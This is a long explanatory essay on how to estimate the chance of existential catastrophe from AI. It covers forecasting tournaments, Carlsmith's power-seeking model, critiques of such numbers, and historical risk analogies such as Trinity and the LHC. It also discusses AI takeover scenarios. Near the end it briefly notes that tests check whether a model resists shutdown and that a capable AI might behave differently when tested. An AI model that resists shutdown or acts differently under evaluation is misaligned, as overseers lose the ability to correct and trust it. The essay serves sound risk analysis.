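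The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

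The experts had thought that result almost four times as likely as the other group had, so it favours them by nearly four to one. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would have averaged their forecasts of extinction to get about 1.7 per cent. Reweighting the groups on the Olympiad alone would raise that average to about 2.4 per cent. Even this increase is probably too large, since being right about a mathematics contest is weak evidence of being right about whether AI will kill anyone. But faster progress is also a reason for both groups to raise their forecasts, which this calculation leaves out.

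Superforecasters do expect serious harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave a median 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for experts. Some of the figures in surveys of this kind are high partly because they include financial losses. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

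Forecasts of extinction on the public forecasting site Metaculus fall between those of the tournament's two groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the site's mean estimate as a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100, of which AI accounts for about three percentage points.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Another approach is to divide the question into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). He considered only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and begin when misaligned AI systems seek power. Each percentage below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

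| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40 per cent | 21 per cent |
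| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five figures by ten points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that alignment proves so difficult is 30 or 50 per cent, yet that much uncertainty about all five figures makes the highest result more than six times the lowest. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

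The table makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who now thinks such systems are almost certain to be possible by 2070 might raise the first figure from 65 to 95 per cent, which alone would raise the result to 7.5 per cent. Someone who agrees with Pinker that engineers will build in adequate safeguards might reduce the third from 40 to 4 per cent, which would lower the result to 0.5 per cent.

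Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to using single numbers when each step is so uncertain. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 20 per cent and in one where it is 0.2 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, although there is an even chance that the true risk is tiny. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Knowing this is useful if research can show which world we are in. But someone who has to decide before finding out should use the average, because in this example they have an even chance of facing the 20 per cent risk.

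### Vivid stories and long chains

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a conference of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, even though its scenario could not happen without the first group's happening too.

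The same effect may explain why AI Impacts got higher answers when its question mentioned loss of control, since those words suggest how the disaster would happen. It is also a reason to be careful with the ending of *AI 2027*. The secret infections, chemical spray and drones each make the story easier to imagine, but the whole sequence is much less probable than AI taking over in some way.

Dividing a claim into many steps can make it seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage gave him about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it the next year. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than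 it first seemed.

AI safety could work the same way. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a disaster happens only if two safeguards both fail. Each safeguard fails 80 per cent of the time if control is hard and 20 per cent if it is easy. Each therefore has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent. But the real chance that both fail is 34 per cent, because one failure is a sign that control is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too. Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, but he still has to imagine what he would believe after several events that have never happened.

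A long chain also covers only one route. Carlsmith's figure leaves out engineered pandemics, accidental wars and the gradual loss of human influence. If there were four independent routes to an existential catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.115

or about 11.5 per cent. If the routes overlapped completely, it would be only 3 per cent. Adding routes can raise the total a good deal, but only if each is plausible in its own right.

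### Are these numbers worth anything?

All of these calculations start from somebody's judgement. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such judgements in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published on AI as Normal Technology. They write in the subtitle that "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, but point out that governments still have to set priorities and, for example, spend little time on the risk of alien invasion.

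They consider three ways to justify a probability and think all of them fail here. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of species that have built superintelligent machines. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from accepted physics, but there is no accepted theory of how advanced AI will behave. People may trust a weather forecaster without understanding her method because it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, but nobody has a similar record of forecasting extinctions.

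Such a record would be very hard to build even with more cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. If her estimates were right, the chance of seeing no disasters was 37 per cent. If the true chance of each disaster was 1 in 10,000, it was 99 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one, although the figures differ by a factor of 100.

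Existing data cannot settle how likely extinction is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend drawn from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years cannot be disproved by itself, because it is compatible with everyone being alive in 2036. Claims about the steps that might lead to extinction can be tested, as the participants in the 2023 project tried to do.

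One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. If a family cares only about average cost and declines to pay £200 a year to insure a £400,000 house against fire, it is acting as if the yearly chance of a fire were below 1 in 2,000. Likewise, a government that lets companies build more powerful AI is acting as if the danger were small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. That assumption may be right, but critics cannot question the figure behind it if nobody has stated it.

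The reply is sound, but its defenders sometimes overstate what it proves. The family's choice shows only an upper limit on how likely they think the loss is, and only if they turned down the insurance because they thought it wasn't worth the price. They might have no savings, or distrust the insurer. Similarly, a government might allow AI development because it doubts it could stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept that every policy assumes something about the risk, and still object to giving a guess more authority by writing it as a percentage.

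*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus, defends numerical estimates on other grounds. They let others track who predicts AI progress well, and they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. In the tournament, for example, the superforecasters gave a figure of 2.3 per cent for the Mathematical Olympiad, so everyone can now see how far off they were. Their error would have been harder to judge if they had only written "unlikely".

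One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would make matters worse. How governments should act without a reliable estimate is a separate question for decision theory.

### What interest rates can and cannot show

Investors have money at stake, so some economists have looked for their opinion in the price of borrowing. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in 2023. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have less reason to save for old age. People who expect AI to make them fabulously rich also have less reason to save, because an extra pound will be worth little to them by then. In both cases people would save less and try to borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. A small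 addition to Ramsey's formula covers both:

r = δ + h + ηg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. As before, δ is pure time preference, η is the rate at which extra money loses its value as people get richer, and g is growth. If η is 1, interest rates should rise by 28 percentage points if investors become certain that growth will rise from 2 to 30 per cent a year. In early 2023 the American government could borrow for 30 years at only about 1.5 per cent above inflation. Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades, and that anyone who did expect it was betting against the market.

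The test works much better for explosive growth than for extinction. Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade is about 1.05 per cent a year, so if every investor agreed with him, the formula would add only about one percentage point to interest rates. Rates often move that far because of inflation, government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they put the chance of extinction below one in ten.

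Investors may also be wrong, as the superforecasters were about the Mathematical Olympiad. In most markets, a few well-informed people can correct a mistaken price because they make money by doing so. Someone who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Even someone who is sure of extinction therefore has little reason to bet large sums on it.

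Other effects of AI could push rates down. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, even if they expect the economy to boom. The formula misses this because it assumes that the new wealth will reach them. A sharp rise in long-term rates would also be hard to interpret on its own, because investors would save less whether they expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

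## What do earlier warnings of unprecedented disaster show?

People who fear AI often cite experts who dismissed a danger shortly before it became real, while sceptics cite predicted disasters that never came. Both sets of cases are real, but each side chooses the ones that suit it, and nobody has a complete list of past warnings from which to count how many came true. The cases are more useful for learning how people at the time could have told a good warning from a bad one.

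### Dangers that experts dismissed

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that afternoon while crossing a London street, though historians dispute the exact timing. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. Less than 12 years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

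Rutherford's remark was more careful than the legend suggests. Badash (1986) quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford was discussing atoms bombarded with protons from a new accelerator, which was a hopeless way to produce energy. The qualifications soon disappeared. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported, under the words "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved hopes of getting energy from atoms to be moonshine. The historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down the possibility to delay it.

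Szilard did not have a workable design either. He patented the chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one, and he relied partly on particles that nobody had shown to exist. He had not yet tested uranium when he learned in January 1939 that other scientists had split it, according to Physics Today (1976). A physicist would have had good reasons to ignore him in 1934. Those reasons no longer held after 1939, and Szilard had the advantage of already knowing what discovery to look for.

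Even then, Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it, but he did not dispute the figure, which is the same one that Hubinger and Hinton gave for AI. Fermi went on to test the idea, and led the team that produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942.

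Warnings of a pandemic were based on more precedent. In September 2019 a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared about three months later and led to nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate. Many governments had heard such warnings for years and still did not have enough masks. But in 1976 the American government had vaccinated more than 40 million people for a swine flu pandemic that never came. Past pandemics showed that another would come, but not which virus would cause it or when.

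*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with a warning given before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. Managers launched anyway, and all seven people aboard died. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but none had taken off in such cold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that people managing risks often have only experts' rough judgements. But the engineers did have damaged seals from earlier flights. The Hugging Face break-in is similar evidence, though much further removed from the disaster people fear.

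### Disasters that did not come

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines that decade killed a few million. New varieties of wheat and rice had greatly increased harvests, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

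Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the famine, because he had said that nothing could, and Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when his book appeared. His mistake was to project population growth while assuming that farming would improve too little to matter. Someone who projects the growth of AI's abilities but assumes that safety methods will not improve risks the same mistake. But this should not reassure sceptics too much. The new wheat was ready in time because the agronomist Norman Borlaug had begun the work that produced it in 1944, more than 20 years before Ehrlich's book appeared.

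The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth, while the engineers replied that their repairs had prevented the failures.

The uneventful New Year's Day in 2000 fits both the view that repairs prevented a disaster and the view that the millennium bug was never a serious danger. Comparing countries that prepared thoroughly with those that did not is a better test. Italy and Russia did much less than Britain or the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on computers, and they benefited when foreign suppliers repaired shared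 software. Engineers had also found real faults by setting computers' clocks forward. One fault that they missed caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate pregnant women's ages and give more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real, but some forecasts of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

AI forecasts will soon be tested too. Pinker pointed out in late November 2026 that 2027, the year the *AI 2027* team had called most likely when they published, was about six weeks away. He added that their median dates were somewhat later. In their story, humanity survives until mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against their forecast of how fast AI improves but would not show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

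### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

Scientists have at least twice tried to calculate whether their own work might destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If that released enough heat to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory that built the bomb, consulted the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that they needed more experiments, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*.

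A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, so the physicists compared that loss with the energy they could expect from fusion. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react much more readily than anyone expected. Even so, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

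People still disagree about how certain the scientists were before Trinity that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The journalist John Horgan writes in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, told him he had been completely certain. A 2026 forum post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, likewise rejects the popular story that the scientists went ahead with the test thinking it might kill everyone. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, writing that scientists could not call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react.

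The odds that people often quote are no help, because two accounts of them conflict. Both come from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. In Horgan's account, Compton allegedly calculated the chance as slightly less than one in three million. The accounts disagree on whether the figure was a limit or a result, and their numbers differ by a factor of nine. The 1946 report compares energies and gives no odds.

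The physicists were right about the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that even the oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, before a bomb could ignite them, and the bomb would have to be enormous. But American bomb designers made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*), because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Expert physicists who understood the basic theory and knew that lives depended on their work had still missed something important.

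### The collider, and the chance that the argument is wrong

In 2008 CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Beforehand, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same matter.

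CERN asked five physicists to review the danger. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with as much energy as the collider produces or more. They estimated that cosmic rays had already caused as many such collisions on Earth as about 100,000 complete collider programmes would. But anything created by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while something created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore also cited white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and still exist.

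That was a better argument than CERN's previous one. A 2003 review had relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which physicists widely accept but have never observed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out this change and notes that the new review found "no conceivable danger", a stronger claim than the research behind it had made. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written that research. In a talk at Oxford, he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

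Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk, while the possibility that the report is right contributes only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

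One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, needed about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about three in 1,000.

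The other figure, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if the report is wrong, is much harder to defend. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion, so the risk might be tiny even then. If it were one in a million, the total risk would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the figure should be for the collider, so they wanted more work on it before CERN relied on the review. Their argument shows that a claim of one in a billion needs more support than one calculation can provide, but it does not show that the true risk is one in a million.

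More arguments can help if they don't share the same weakness. If two independent arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Several arguments supported the case against dangerous black holes. Even if black holes did not evaporate, they would probably carry an electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped, and survived, many of those made by cosmic rays. Even if they had no charge, the survival of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds.

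The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, has calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Suppose there is an even chance that his model is badly wrong, and the danger would be 5 per cent if it is. The estimate falls to

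0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

or about 48 per cent. A small doubt would hardly change it, since one chance in 1,000 of a flaw would lower it only to 89.9 per cent. But theories about future AI have had far less testing than the physics of cosmic rays, so they deserve much larger doubts.

People who put the risk from AI close to zero have the opposite problem. Someone who puts it at one in a million, but allows a 10 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the risk is really 1 per cent, should raise their estimate to about one in 1,000. Allowing for error could raise or lower estimates between these extremes, such as Carlsmith's 5 per cent.

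### Nobody observes their own extinction

A simpler reply to warnings of extinction, that humanity is still here, is weak for a reason Tegmark and Bostrom explained in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* If people on a million planets ran the same experiment and it was harmless, all million planets would survive. If it destroyed 999 planets in every 1,000, a thousand would survive. In both cases, all the survivors would find their planet intact.

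Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen may reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed being killed. Survival may therefore be some evidence that a risk was low, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of that risk.

Brookhaven's safety case left out this effect, and its collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake. They based their correction on the age of the Earth. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. The corrected estimate put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, which supported Brookhaven's original conclusion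 that its machine was safe.

The same bias affects the geological record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) discusses the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. A much larger impact might have left no animals from which humans could evolve. People who estimate such dangers only from Earth's past may be too confident, because they could not have evolved on a planet with a much worse history.

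Sceptics are right that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this record can't show how good the predictions were, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The record is a better guide to mass death, which leaves survivors to write about it. Chroniclers described the Black Death, for example, which by most estimates killed at least a third of Europe's population. Neither record includes a superintelligence, so surviving every earlier technology doesn't test whether people would survive that one.

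### Checks that helped

Even a complete list of past warnings would not settle whether the warning about AI is right. If 95 per cent of them had been false, people would still have to work out whether this one was more like Ehrlich's false prediction of famine or the engineers' correct warning about *Challenger*'s seals. Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic power also doesn't show that confident dismissals are usually wrong, because people tend to forget the many proposed inventions that experts rightly called impossible.

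Some of the checks would be useful again. Teller, who had raised the fear about the atmosphere, helped write the calculation that answered it. Ord and colleagues recommend making this routine, with one team trying to assess a danger objectively, another trying to demonstrate it, and each criticising the other's work in turn. CERN's review would have been more convincing if its critics had played such a role.

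Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a theory's predictions about smaller and more common events. Engineers did this before 2000 by setting computer clocks forward. AI developers can similarly test whether a model tries to avoid being switched off, but Bostrom warns that a capable AI, unlike a clock, might behave differently during a test.

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. A company's figure would deserve much less trust than the calculations of the 1940s, which started from well-tested laws of radiation. If companies published their reasoning along with the figure, outsiders could look for mistakes in it, as Tegmark and Bostrom did with Brookhaven's reasoning.

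## Do people discount distant catastrophes, and have they discounted this one?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people neglect disasters they have never experienced, and some writers use these reasons to explain why the public is not more afraid of AI. But people can also fear a danger too much. Opinion polls can show whether the public does dismiss the danger, which is worth checking before using either kind of explanation.

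### Reasons for neglect

In 2008 Yudkowsky published an essay on how common errors of judgement might affect thinking about global catastrophes. He began with availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

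Another demonstration in the same paper has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people think letters such as K are more often the first letter of English words than the third, supposedly because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In 1998 Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German and found that people's estimates followed the real frequencies fairly well.

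People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so this habit would make one seem less likely than it is. Yudkowsky compared this to the way people on flood plains tend to prepare only for floods as bad as those they remember. A dam that stops small floods can therefore leave them less prepared for a large one.

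An experiment by Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev in 2004 is closer to that situation. People chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. When the researchers told them the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble. When people had to learn the odds by trying out both options, 72 per cent took it. Most of them made only about 15 trials across the two options, and someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss.

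Yudkowsky also discussed people's insensitivity to the number of victims. In the early 1990s Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky thought that people who hear about billions of deaths also fail to feel the difference in scale.

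But people also read in the questionnaire that even 200,000 was only about 2 per cent of the birds, so they may have been responding to the small percentages. Other studies have found that people will pay more to prevent more damage. In a related 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much to one named, hungry girl as to a campaign that described millions of hungry people with statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

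A third explanation is psychological distance. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to imagine doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year. Students who imagined next year described the activities more abstractly. For example, they described reading a science fiction book as broadening one's horizons rather than turning pages. People might likewise think about a disaster in 2060 too abstractly to act on it.

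This is the weakest of the four explanations. In 2022 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the published experiments on psychological distance, allowing for journals' preference for positive results, and concluded that the literature had greatly overestimated the effects. Trope and Liberman's theory of psychological distance also doesn't clearly predict that people will neglect distant dangers. They think distance makes people care more about whether a goal is desirable and less about whether it is practical, which could make human survival seem more important.

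The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of people often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. In March 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same error in Americans' estimates of how fast the coronavirus was spreading. People became more willing to support social distancing after the researchers corrected their error.

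If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo thinks, it will grow eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in three. Someone who expects linear growth will badly underestimate this. It would also be a mistake to assume that the doubling must continue. The coronavirus spread exponentially at first and then slowed down.

### Is it much worse if nobody survives?

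Parfit described a different kind of neglect at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. At today's population, the first difference is about 8 billion deaths and the second about 80 million. He thought the second was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion. If a few people survived, they could rebuild and have descendants for most of that time.

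Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in 2019 on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In their version, one catastrophe killed 80 per cent of humanity and the other killed everyone. The table shows how many people in their main American study agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater, and how their answers changed when the researchers altered the question.

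| Version of the question | Agreed with Parfit |
|---|---|
| Catastrophes that kill people | 23 per cent |
| The same catastrophes, but for zebras | 44 per cent |
| Catastrophes that sterilise people without killing them | 47 per cent |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 per cent |
| With a far better future for humanity if it survives | 77 per cent |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. More people chose the second difference when nobody died or when the victims were animals, so the researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. Reminding people of the long-term consequences also led more of them to choose the second difference, which suggests that some had not thought about the future.

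Half of those who got the reminder still disagreed with Parfit, so oversight alone doesn't explain their answers. Killing 80 per cent of humanity causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20 per cent, so someone who cares mainly about existing people can reasonably think the first loss is worse. Such a person would take little comfort in being assured that a few people would probably survive.

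### Reasons for alarm

In the late 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first. Experts on risk put it 20th, and their rankings matched annual deaths more closely. Slovic and his colleagues found that people especially dread dangers that they cannot control and that could kill many people at once. People also tend to worry more about dangers that are new, invisible and poorly understood. Extinction from AI has all these features.

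Dread can itself cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. But Slovic thought dread reflected more than ignorance. People may reasonably care about whether a danger could suddenly get much worse, which average yearly deaths don't measure.

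Vivid detail can also make a danger seem larger. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. They offered an average of $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, but $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. The detailed ending of *AI 2027* could frighten readers in a similar way.

Fear can also spread from person to person, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in 1999. News coverage makes a danger easy to recall, so people worry and talk about it, and journalists and politicians respond by giving it more attention. Those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. One of their examples was Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme linked it to cancer in children, and frightened parents stopped buying apples. Alar's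 maker soon withdrew it, though Kuran and Sunstein thought the danger had been greatly exaggerated.

In a 2015 experiment, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues gave one person articles about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person described it to a second, who described it to a third, and so on through ten people. The facts gradually dropped out or became inaccurate, but impressions of the danger survived better, because people reshaped the message to fit what they already thought. In the researchers' computer simulations, small initial biases became more extreme as the message spread. A group that was already worried could come to exaggerate the danger, and a group that wasn't could come to play it down.

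The September 2026 warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton spread in much the way that Kuran and Sunstein describe, but true warnings can spread that way as well as false ones.

### Why a bias does not settle the argument

Either side can use this research against the other. People who fear AI can say that sceptics ignore extinction because they have never seen one, and sceptics can answer that believers have seen too many films about killer robots. Both arguments appeal to availability, and both could be right about how the other side came to its views.

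Psychologists can measure an error when they know the right answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew that the pollution index would reach about 22,000, and Slovic's team could count deaths. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so nobody can measure whether people underestimate it. Even if researchers showed that people usually underestimate unfamiliar dangers, this one might still be tiny.

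Yudkowsky ended his 2008 essay with a similar warning, advising readers to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before explaining the psychological reasons for the mistake. A man who constantly worries about his health may still have cancer, and his doctor would need to examine him to find out.

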